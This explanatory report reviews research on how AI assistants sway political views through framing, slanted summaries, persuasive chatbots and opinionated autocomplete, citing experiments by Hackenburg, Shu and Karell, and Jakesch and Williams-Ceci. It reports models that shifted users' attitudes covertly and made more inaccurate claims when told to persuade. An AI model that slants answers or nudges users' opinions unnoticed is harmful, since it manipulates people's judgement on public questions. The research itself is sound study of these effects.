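# How AI assistants can shape public opinion through framing, tone, ranking and labels, and how to recognise it

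## What framing is and how it differs from open persuasion

People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini political questions, such as what a ballot measure would do, where two candidates differ or whether a tariff has raised prices. An answer of three hundred words has to leave out nearly everything that bears on the question. Framing means presenting a subject so that some aspects stand out and others recede, and it can change a reader's judgement without a single false statement. In explicit persuasion, such as a campaign speech, the author openly tries to change someone's mind. Answers are slanted if they systematically favour one side of a dispute, whether or not anyone intended it.

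Most researchers start from the definition that Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave in 1993. He wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". Selection determines which facts a text contains, and salience is how easily a reader notices and remembers them. A fact in the opening sentence is more salient than the same fact in a subordinate clause near the end. Entman said a writer can use a frame to define a problem, point to its causes, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. He also stressed omission, because readers can't consider information they never see.

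### Rewording the same facts, or choosing different ones

Political scientists distinguish equivalency framing, which presents the same information in different words, from emphasis framing, which highlights different true facts about the same subject.

The best-known example of equivalency framing is the disease problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak likely to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to combat it. One group read the programmes' results described as lives saved, and the other read them described as deaths.

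| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will: 28% chose it |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will: 78% chose it |

Saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, so the two certain options have the same outcome. The two gambles are also equivalent, each saving 200 people on average (1/3 × 600). The change of wording cut support for the certain option by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people avoid risk when they see outcomes as gains and accept it when they see them as losses.

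Experiments published in 2014 by the psychologist David Mandel give a serious reason to doubt that this is a lapse of logic. He found that most people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. When he made it clear that the numbers were exact, the framing effect vanished. If he is right, the two wordings gave the students different information, although neither was false.

Emphasis framing is the more common kind in political answers. A reporter for Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) asked Claude about a campaign finance measure on the California ballot. Claude gave plenty of useful information, but summarised the measure as being all about giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was really about the influence of big money in politics. Both descriptions may be defensible. In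 Entman's terms, they define different problems. In the first, candidates have too few ways to pay for a campaign, and in the second, donors have too much power. The question a voter starts from therefore depends on which description they read.

Experiments have shown that emphasis can move opinion. In 1997 the political scientists Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley had students watch one of two television news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Students whose report focused on free speech were more tolerant of the rally than those whose report focused on public order. This shift is hard to call a mistake, because the viewers had heard different considerations and gave weight to the ones they heard.

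No perfectly neutral summary exists against which to measure an assistant's answer. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, 2026) quotes OpenAI's election policy, which describes ChatGPT as designed not to "conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge [users] in a particular direction". But every short answer omits relevant facts, and it is hard to distinguish omissions that nudge users from those that save space.

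A related effect, agenda-setting, concerns which subjects people think are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw found in 1972 that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, had ranked the issues of the 1968 presidential campaign in almost the same order as the news media had. When a user asks an assistant what is at stake in an election, the few issues it lists can set an agenda in the same way.

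### How an assistant's answer is made

Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. The model is then most likely to describe an issue in the ways that are common in that writing, and it gives thin or wrong descriptions of subjects that few people have written about. In later training, people compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to build a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answer the raters would prefer, and then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well. The raters' tastes, and the guidelines the developer gives them, can therefore affect the assistant's tone and which claims it caveats. Latent bias is slant that an assistant shows without anyone asking for it.

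The company that offers an assistant to the public, called the operator, gives it standing instructions in a system prompt. This prompt comes before the user's first message, and the user usually cannot see it. The operator can use it to steer answers on chosen subjects. Prompted bias is slant that appears because a user, operator or experimenter instructed the model to take a side.

Many assistants also search the web and pass the pages they find to the model along with the question. NPR reports that political campaigns and other influence operations now write pages so that chatbots will pick them up, a practice called generative engine optimization. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told NPR that an answer about a candidate may simply reflect who worked hardest to get into it.

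The work need not be partisan. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver. Chatbots did not recognise that the office he was running for was real. He obtained profiles on Ballotpedia, an online reference work on elections, for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the race.

Finally, an assistant's answers can depend on what it has stored about the user. ChatGPT's memory condenses earlier conversations and uses them to tailor later answers, even if the user never asked it to remember anything, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. With memory switched off, models often still have access to a user's full name and approximate location.

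Outsiders can rarely tell which of these stages produced a given tilt. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI affects people's experience of the world, pointed out in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources.

### What sets an assistant apart from a newspaper

Newspapers also frame the news, but a newspaper gives all its readers the same page, and rivals can quote that page to criticise it. A search engine returns a list of headlines that may contradict each other. An assistant combines its sources into one answer, and the reader may never learn that they disagreed.

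The exchange is also private. NPR followed Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old in Morgantown, West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. When he raised immigration, ChatGPT described Senator Shelley Moore Capito's positions in some detail, covering border enforcement, funding for the immigration agencies and a named act. It found less detailed material on her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and did not fill the gap with generic party positions. That choice was defensible, but it left Capito described more fully than Anderson. Nobody else could have noticed this if Johnson had not shared the conversation with a reporter.

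Commentators are often too sure about how far people take such answers as neutral. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, in which those who used a voter-information chatbot rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased. Its designers had built it to be nonpartisan, so the ratings may have been accurate.

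General surveys, by contrast, have found little trust in AI for political information. In a study by the National Conference on Citizenship, a US civic organisation, and researchers from the Carter Center, only about 22% of Americans had much or fair confidence that AI could give neutral information about candidates, according to Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية*. In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, just 1% of respondents trusted chatbots' answers to political questions, compared with 27% for national news organisations, as Mediafax's *Alegătorii din SUA apelează tot mai des la inteligența artificială* reports. People may well distrust chatbots in general and still believe a particular answer, but these figures don't show how often that happens.

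### How many people ask assistants about politics

Estimates of how many US adults use AI chatbots for information about the 2026 midterm elections run from 8% to 40%. The low figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), which surveyed 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October. The share was 11% among people under 50 and 4% among older adults. Of those who used chatbots for the election, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, 71% were checking something they had heard or read, and 40% (about 3% of all adults) wanted suggestions for how to vote.

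In the NCoC and Carter Center study, 40% of participants had used AI for at least one election task, up from 28% earlier. Lebanon24 reports that 25% had used chatbots to learn about candidates for Congress or governor, up from 14% two weeks before.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each survey counted. Pew's figure covers people who say they are using chatbots to find information related to the 2026 elections. A count of anyone who has done at least one election task also includes people who once asked for a polling place and wouldn't describe that as getting election information. Timing matters too, since interest rises as a vote approaches, but a jump from 14% to 25% in two weeks is steep enough to suggest that differences between the samples contributed.

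Other surveys from 2026 fall between these figures or slightly above them, and they too count different things:

- AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) put the use of chatbots for news at 11%, up from 6% in 2024.
- Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's general survey from February, found that 49% of adults use chatbots at all, 42% use them to search for information and 13% to get news.
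- A May survey of registered voters by caucusai, in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, found 15% who planned to seek political information from chatbots.
- In the political consultants' survey, 20% of respondents connected their use of AI with politics, elections or voting.
- Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found in April that about 56% of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves at most 44% who do so even occasionally.

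None of these counts includes everyone who reads machine-written political text. Six in ten adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and they must include many people who would never think of consulting a chatbot.

### What open persuasion achieves

Two large experiments published in December 2025 measured how much a model can change people's views when researchers instruct it to argue for a side. Their results are a baseline for judging the subtler effects of framing.

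*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, some months before the 2024 vote, roughly 2,300 participants rated their support for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump on a 100-point scale and wrote down their reasons. The researchers gave those reasons to a chatbot and had each participant talk for about six minutes with a randomly assigned pro-Trump or pro-Harris version. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking with the pro-Harris version, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020 (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump after talking with the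 pro-Trump version (Smithsonian magazine, *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*). In Canada and Poland the shifts averaged around ten points.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiments, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that inaccuracies were a particular problem when a chatbot supported right-wing positions, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. They connect this imbalance with gaps in what the models "know".

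*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive. In them, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, typically for seven turns and nine minutes. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. On average, the conversations moved ratings by 9.4 points. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

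The researchers found that telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than facts. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. The developers' own later training had a much larger effect. Two releases of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

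The conditions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across all conditions, an automated check that the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When told to argue from facts, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Under the combination of conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, opinions shifted by 15.9 points and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

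However, the falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more convincing. It seems more likely that a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of good ones.

Skilled humans are a tougher comparison for AI than advertisements. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI was more persuasive than opponents who included the top performers from a persuasion tournament and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions.

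Points on a 100-point scale are easy to picture but hard to compare with results on other scales, so many experimenters report an effect size, usually Cohen's d:

d = (average of the group that saw the text − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

The effect size d is the shift in people's average answer divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a 5-point shift gives d = 0.2. If people answer more alike and the standard deviation is only 10 points, the same shift gives d = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With bell-shaped answers, d = 0.2 means that about 58% of the people who saw the text score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the text had no effect. When the Many Labs project repeated the disease problem with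 36 groups of participants in 2014, the effect was about 0.6. Because d is based on averages, it doesn't show whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved a lot.

These results bear on framing because the best tactic was to present many facts for one side, which is selection in Entman's sense taken to its extreme. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and could discount what they read. Someone who asks an assistant what a ballot measure does gets no such warning. An ordinary slanted answer is also much less one-sided, since nobody has told the assistant to win the argument. The figures for open persuasion do not show which of these differences matters more.

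Framing and open persuasion also differ in reach. Smithsonian magazine quotes Ethan Porter, a political scientist at George Washington University who took no part in the experiments, as saying that it will be very hard to get people to engage with persuasive chatbots outside the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues identify the same obstacle. It hardly applies to framing, because people who read a slanted answer have already chosen to ask the chatbot a question.

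## Accurate history summaries that moved readers' opinions

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether factual summaries can affect readers' opinions. They had 1,912 adults in the United States read short summaries of two historical events, taken from Wikipedia or written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then asked for their views on related issues. The AI summaries were factually accurate, but readers of GPT-4o's default version gave slightly more liberal answers than readers of Wikipedia's.

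One event was the Seattle General Strike, in which some 65,000 workers stopped work from 6 to 11 February 1919. The other was the Third World Liberation Front's campaign. The Front was a coalition of student groups that in 1968 began to demand courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour, and its protests led many universities to create Ethnic Studies departments. The researchers wanted events that few Americans would know, but that people had written enough about for a model to summarise well.

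### How the researchers made the four versions

Each participant read about both events in one of four versions, chosen at random. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper that appears to draw on the same participants, describes how the team produced the texts in 2024.

For the default version, the system prompt told GPT-4o to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal version, the team filled the system prompt with questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and the liberal answer to each. The conservative version used the conservative answers. The team used the same survey answers for both events, so GPT-4o had to apply general political opinions to a particular strike or protest. For the Wikipedia version, the team downloaded the current articles and trimmed them lightly to match the length of the AI summaries.

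The default version tests for latent bias, and the liberal and conservative versions test for prompted bias.

After each summary, participants answered questions about current issues related to the event, such as whether strikes are appropriate or curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), with 3 as moderate and 4 as somewhat liberal, and averaged each person's scores across the two events.

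### How accurate accounts of one strike can differ

Two published accounts of the Seattle strike, neither of them among the four versions, illustrate how differently a writer can truthfully describe it. *Remembering the 1919 Seattle General Strike* (2026), an anniversary article in the Seattle newspaper The Stranger, introduces it as a stoppage "protesting low wages and rampant union-busting by wealthy corporation owners". The *Seattle General Strike Project*, a University of Washington history website, introduces it as the start of "a tumultuous era of post-World War I labor conflict" in which strikes shut down whole industries and threatened civil unrest.

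The first account opens with a grievance and a culprit, while the second opens with a threat to public order. The Stranger later describes residents collecting rubbish and opening food halls, but also mentions that shops closed and streetcars stopped. A writer who opened with the closed shops, left out the food halls and ended with the strike's failure would be just as accurate, but would give readers a much less favourable impression of the strikers.

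The experiment's four versions shared some facts. Karell and colleagues had ChatGPT draft quiz questions that a reader could answer from any version, then checked the questions and summaries by hand. But each version could also include facts that the others left out, so the results measure the choice of facts and the choice of words together and can't show which had the larger effect.

### What readers thought afterwards

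| Version | Average opinion (1 to 5) | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| Default GPT-4o | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| Liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| Conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences are statistically significant, including after a correction for making several comparisons at once.

A shift of 0.1 points is small. It would result if one reader in ten moved a single step, say from moderate to somewhat liberal, and the other nine didn't move at all. With bell-shaped answers, about 56% of the people who read the default version, rather than 50%, would score above the average Wikipedia reader. Stretched onto a 100-point scale, the shift is 2.5 points, while the openly persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues tested moved people by 9.4 on average. (The questions were different,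 so this comparison is rough.)

Shu and colleagues describe the change as a shift from a moderate stance to leaning towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound bigger than it is. The two averages fall just on either side of 3.5, the halfway point between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal".

They also describe the effects of latent and prompted bias as comparable in size. This is true of the conservative version, but the liberal version moved readers about twice as far as the default did.

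The widest gap in the experiment, 0.31 points, is between the liberal and conservative versions. GPT-4o wrote both about the same events, and the researchers changed only the political opinions in the system prompt. This is better evidence that framing alone can move readers' opinions than any comparison with Wikipedia, whose texts differ from GPT-4o's in many ways besides slant.

### Doubts about the default version

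The result for the default version is the most interesting, because that version resembles what ordinary users see, but it is also the least robust result. When Shu and colleagues divided readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default version had no significant effect on any group. The liberal version moved all three groups by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives, who moved 0.17 points to the right.

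This could simply be because smaller groups give less precise estimates, so an effect that just passes the test in the full sample can fail it in every group. However, the researchers also ran Bayesian analyses, which can weigh the evidence for no effect against the evidence for some effect, and found moderate support for no effect in each group. The two results can't both be right as they stand, since an effect on readers as a whole has to come from some of them. The default version probably did have an effect, but one too small for this sample to measure precisely, so a repeat of the experiment might well not detect it.

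Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction to write a conservative version may have conflicted with the model's latent bias and produced a less effective text. Readers may also have resisted a view they disliked, although conservatives showed no such resistance to the liberal version.

Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline either. Karell and colleagues say they don't believe any source can be unbiased, and that they chose Wikipedia because people would plausibly read it. A different baseline would change which texts look slanted. The midpoint between the averages for the liberal and conservative versions is 3.515. The default version's average is about 0.05 points to the left of that, and Wikipedia's is about 0.05 to the right. Measured from the midpoint, both texts would look slightly slanted, in opposite directions. The midpoint isn't necessarily neutral either, since one prompt may have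 pushed harder than the other.

Wikipedia is still the right comparison for the narrower question of what happens when people switch from an encyclopedia to an assistant. Many people are switching without choosing to. When Karell and colleagues searched Google for the Seattle strike, an AI summary appeared above the link to Wikipedia.

Another objection is that the team told GPT-4o it was a historian and teacher. Few users do this, and a model in that role may imitate the way academics write about strikes and student protest. Shu and colleagues reply that GPT-4o's summaries kept their liberal framing under a simpler system prompt that assigned no such role.

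They also had GPT-4o summarise a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, and again found that the default framing tended to be liberal. This helps address a problem with the main experiment. Its strikers and student radicals were both on the left, so summaries that simply favoured whichever group they described would have looked liberal, but such summaries would not look liberal when describing a protest against unions. The extra checks examined only the texts, so they are evidence that GPT-4o's summaries were slanted, while the evidence that such summaries change minds still comes from two events.

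Those two events also made an effect more likely. Daniel Karell, the senior author, said in an interview for Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) that he had thought there was a good chance of finding nothing. He attributed the effect to the obscurity of the events, and expected that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have made no difference, because people already hold firm views about them. This limits the finding, but the limit may be less reassuring than it seems, because people turn to an assistant for things they don't already know, and a local ballot measure is at least as obscure to most voters as a strike in 1919.

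Some evidence comes from outside history. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results, some of which carried an AI summary framed around an issue's benefits or its harms. They reported that the summaries influenced attitudes. Because the researchers set the stance of each summary, their experiment supports the finding on deliberate framing but does not test the one on latent bias.

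OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, and Shu and colleagues accept that latent bias may vary between models. The size and direction of the default slant were measured on a 2024 model and may not hold for newer ones. The 0.31-point gap between the two prompted versions is less likely to be out of date, because it depends on how people read.

### What readers remembered, and whether a label mattered

Karell and colleagues also tested what people learned from the texts. In the first study, 193 people read about the Seattle strike in either a ChatGPT summary or the University of Washington's account. The team had given ChatGPT the quiz questions and answers in advance, which favoured the AI text. The second study, with the four versions, avoided this by using questions that readers could answer from any of the texts. In both studies, readers of the AI summary remembered more facts than readers of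 the human text, with an effect size of 0.48, more than three times the default version's effect on opinion.

Readers of the liberal and conservative versions also learned more than the Wikipedia readers, and readers of the conservative version learned slightly more than readers of the other two AI texts. So a reader can learn more correct facts from a slanted account than from Wikipedia, and checking those facts won't reveal the slant.

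The recall results also make the difference in opinions harder to interpret. GPT-4o wrote shorter sentences than Wikipedia's editors and scored better on standard measures of readability. If people took in more of the story from the default version, and the story reflects well on strikers and students, their opinions could have moved left even if the summary wasn't slanted. Readability can't fully explain the results, because readers also learned more from the conservative version than from Wikipedia, and their opinions moved the other way. But it could still account for part of a gap as small as 0.1.

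It is unclear how much weight to give the participants' learning, because they answered three multiple-choice questions per event straight after reading. Science News' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* describes experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun in which people who used a search engine to look things up developed deeper knowledge than those who used a chatbot.

In the second recall study, the team also told a random half of the participants whether the text came from an AI or from people. Readers of labelled and unlabelled AI summaries remembered about equally well. Karell and colleagues measured only recall in this study, so the result doesn't show whether the label made anyone more wary of slant. Other studies give reason to doubt that it did. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found in 2025 that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Techno-Science's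 *ChatGPT can alter your memories* describes an experiment in which people watched an animated road accident and read a summary by ChatGPT a day or two later. When the summary named the wrong road sign, 44.8% identified the right one, compared with 83.6% when the summary was correct, and an AI label did not significantly reduce this effect. A suspicious reader could have checked that false detail against their own memory. An accurate but slanted summary contains no false detail to check, and a label identifies only the source of the summary.

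### Whether small shifts add up

Karell says in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), the press release for the study, that the effects "are modest but could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. He was more careful with Dolan, adding that only further research could determine whether they do. Much of the study's importance depends on whether the effects compound, since almost nobody would worry about a single shift of 0.1.

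Whether shifts compound depends mainly on how quickly they fade. Suppose that each answer moves an opinion by s points, and that a share r of the movement survives until the next answer. After many answers the total approaches:

total shift = s ÷ (1 − r)

No one has measured r for this kind of text, but about 40% of the effect of the openly persuasive GPT-4o conversations remained after a month. Using that figure as a rough guide, with s = 0.1 and steady fading, one slanted answer a month produces a total shift that levels off at 0.17 points, not much more than the first answer produced. One a week brings the total to about 0.5 points. For one a day, the formula gives 3.3 points, which is more than the scale has room for, so each new answer would have to add less than the one before. If the remaining 40% never fades, even monthly answers keep adding up. The total therefore depends heavily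 on how often people read slanted answers and how long the effect lasts, and nobody has those numbers.

The sum also assumes that every answer affects the same opinion, but most people don't ask about strikes once a week. A hundred questions on different subjects might shift a hundred opinions by 0.1 each. That would matter less for any one vote, unless the subjects are linked closely enough to shift a person's general outlook.

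The best evidence that such effects compound comes from outside politics. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. Its experiments tested those three kinds of judgement, and people may hold political opinions more stubbornly than perceptual judgements.

Small effects on individual readers can also add up if they all lean the same way, whereas errors in different directions tend to cancel out across a population. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* argues that language models, because they predict text according to frequency, will spread majority accounts of history far more often than minority ones, and that later models will train on the results. Wikipedia also reaches a vast audience, so an assistant's effect depends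 on how its account differs from the one people would otherwise have read.

Finding out whether these shifts in opinion accumulate would take an experiment lasting months. Researchers would give people assistants that differ only in slant, let them ask their own questions, and record how often each subject came up. They would measure opinions beforehand, at intervals, and again some time after people stopped using the assistant, on subjects people had asked about and subjects they hadn't. If the shifts do accumulate, people who asked about a subject more often should change their opinions on it more, and the difference should outlast the experiment.

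## Autocomplete suggestions that shifted writers' attitudes

Autocomplete, the feature in Gmail, Google Docs and similar programs that offers to finish a sentence as a person types, can put slanted text into the writer's own work, where its outside source is less obvious than in a slanted summary. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) found that slanted suggestions changed both what people wrote and what they thought afterwards. A larger study in 2026 found the same on several political issues.

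### An assistant that took sides on social media

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 adults in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. Another third had an assistant that favoured social media, and the rest had one that criticised it. Whenever a writer paused for about a second and a half, suggested text appeared. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ignore it or ask for a different one.

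Both assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers placed a hidden instruction before the writer's text to make the model explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. When a writer argued firmly for the other side, the model still continued the writer's argument, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Together, the instructions produced a strong bias, with 86% of the full sentences that the assistants suggested supporting the chosen side.

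A separate group of 500 judges labelled the opinion in each sentence of the finished posts. Unaided writers criticised social media in 38% of their sentences and praised it in 28%. Compared with them, writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. These estimates come from logistic regression, which compares odds, so the share of such sentences may have less than doubled. Over whole posts, the effect size was 0.5.

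Some participants, who were paid, may have pressed tab just to finish sooner. Haste explains part of the effect, since people who finished in under 160 seconds leaned furthest towards the assistant's side. But the effect size was still 0.34 among those who spent four to six minutes on the post. Writers also took only 11.5% of their sentences entirely from the assistant and wrote 63% entirely themselves.

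In a survey after the writing task, 45% of participants who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The effect sizes were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, less than half the effect on the posts. These are similar to the effects of the deliberately slanted history summaries that Shu and colleagues tested.

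The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a position tend to stick to it. They asked afterwards what participants had believed beforehand, and even these recollections differed between the groups, by 14% of a standard deviation. The researchers had assigned the assistants at random, so the groups should have started with similar views. Some participants had probably revised their memory of their earlier opinion to fit the new one.

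### The same test on political issues

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in total and preregistered both, meaning that they filed their plans before collecting the data.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
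| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Subject of the essay | Standardised testing in education | One of four: the death penalty, genetically modified organisms, felons' voting rights or fracking |
| Side the assistant took | For testing | Liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, conservative on felons' voting rights and fracking |
| Comparison | Unaided writers, and people who read a list of the AI's arguments before writing | Each person's own opinion some weeks earlier, and unaided writers |

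In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The US Supreme Court rejected that constitutional argument in 1976, so the suggestion presents one side of a legal dispute as settled.

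*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who used the assistant in the first experiment ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than unaided writers, on a scale from 1 to 5. Science News gives the same figure without separating the two experiments. The average would shift that much if nearly half the writers moved one step along the scale and the others stayed where they were. As a rough comparison, the shift is more than four times the 0.1 points by which GPT-4o's default history summaries moved readers. It is also equivalent to about 12 points on a 100-point scale, slightly more than Hackenburg and colleagues' openly persuasive chatbots achieved on average, though this comparison is rough too.

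The second experiment fixed the main weakness of the 2023 study by recording participants' opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards its side, while unaided writers did not. The assistant was liberal on two issues and conservative on the other two, so the effect does not depend on the suggestions having a particular political leaning.

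Mor Naaman, the senior author, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. That may be true if they changed their votes, but the experiments measured opinions on issues, and someone who becomes slightly more supportive of fracking may still vote for the same party.

### Why a list of the same arguments did less

A third group in the first experiment read a list of the AI's arguments in favour of testing and then wrote their essays unaided. Their attitudes moved less than those of people who used autocomplete. If the suggestions changed attitudes only by introducing new arguments, the list should have had about the same effect.

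In the abstract of their preprint, Williams-Ceci and colleagues concluded that the influence came partly from people incorporating biased viewpoints into their own writing. In the published abstract, which Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reprints, they claim only that easier access to the biased information does not fully explain the influence. The caution is justified because the list and the autocomplete differed in other ways. People saw the list once, before writing anything, whereas the suggestions kept appearing while they were looking for something to say, and continued sentences they had begun. A cleaner test would show the same suggestions, at the same moments, to a second person who only watches the essay being written.

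If writing does matter, the most likely reason is that people persuade themselves as they write. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, told Dolan several ways this could happen. People may notice that their essay doesn't match their opinion and adjust the opinion they report (cognitive dissonance). They may work out what they think from what they have just written (self-perception). Or the arguments they wrote may be the easiest to remember when they answer the survey question (biased scanning). She added that the team had not designed the experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

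About 30% of the people who used the assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its words, yet their attitudes shifted too. Accepting its text therefore can't be the only way the assistant shifts attitudes. These people probably didn't already agree with the assistant, since in the 2023 study those who disagreed with it accepted fewer suggestions.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated assistant, replaying each person's session during the interview, and reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. One interviewee had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but ended up covering fake news, mental health and harassment because the critical suggestions "weren't wrong". Another disliked the suggestions and wrote rebuttals, but was still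 writing about the subjects the assistant had raised.

The reanalysis found the same pattern on a larger scale. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. This may be partly because someone who is already writing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. However, people were randomly assigned an assistant, and those given the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those given the favourable one wrote more about global connections. This resembles the agenda-setting that McCombs and Shaw found in newspapers, except that it happens while a person is still deciding what to say.

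People might also mistake a suggestion for their own thought. The interviews give this some support, because writers felt in full control as long as they could delete what they had accepted. One writer, having rejected some suggestions, was sure the assistant had had no influence. But another knew that misinformation and hate speech would never have come to mind without it. The surveys asked people whether the assistant had influenced them, which doesn't show how common this confusion is. To find out, researchers would have to ask people some time later which ideas had been their own.

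Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which a starting point pulls later judgements towards it, even when it is irrelevant or wrong. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes a study in which estate agents with seven to nine years' experience relied on manipulated asking prices as heavily as students did. If anchoring were the main cause, a list that people read before writing should have shifted their attitudes at least as much as suggestions that appeared while they wrote, but it shifted them less. This is evidence against anchoring, though not decisive, since each new suggestion could anchor the next sentence.

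The data therefore separate reading one-sided arguments from writing alongside them, but leave all three explanations open.

### What writers noticed, and why warnings failed

In the 2023 study, 10% of the people whose views matched the assistant's noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views it contradicted. In the 2026 study, roughly three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Dolan reports that most denied it had influenced them.

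These figures probably overstate how many people missed the slant. Someone who found the suggestions reasonable but not balanced had no accurate answer to give. Some of the people who denied being influenced were also presumably right, because an average shift doesn't mean that everyone's attitude changed.

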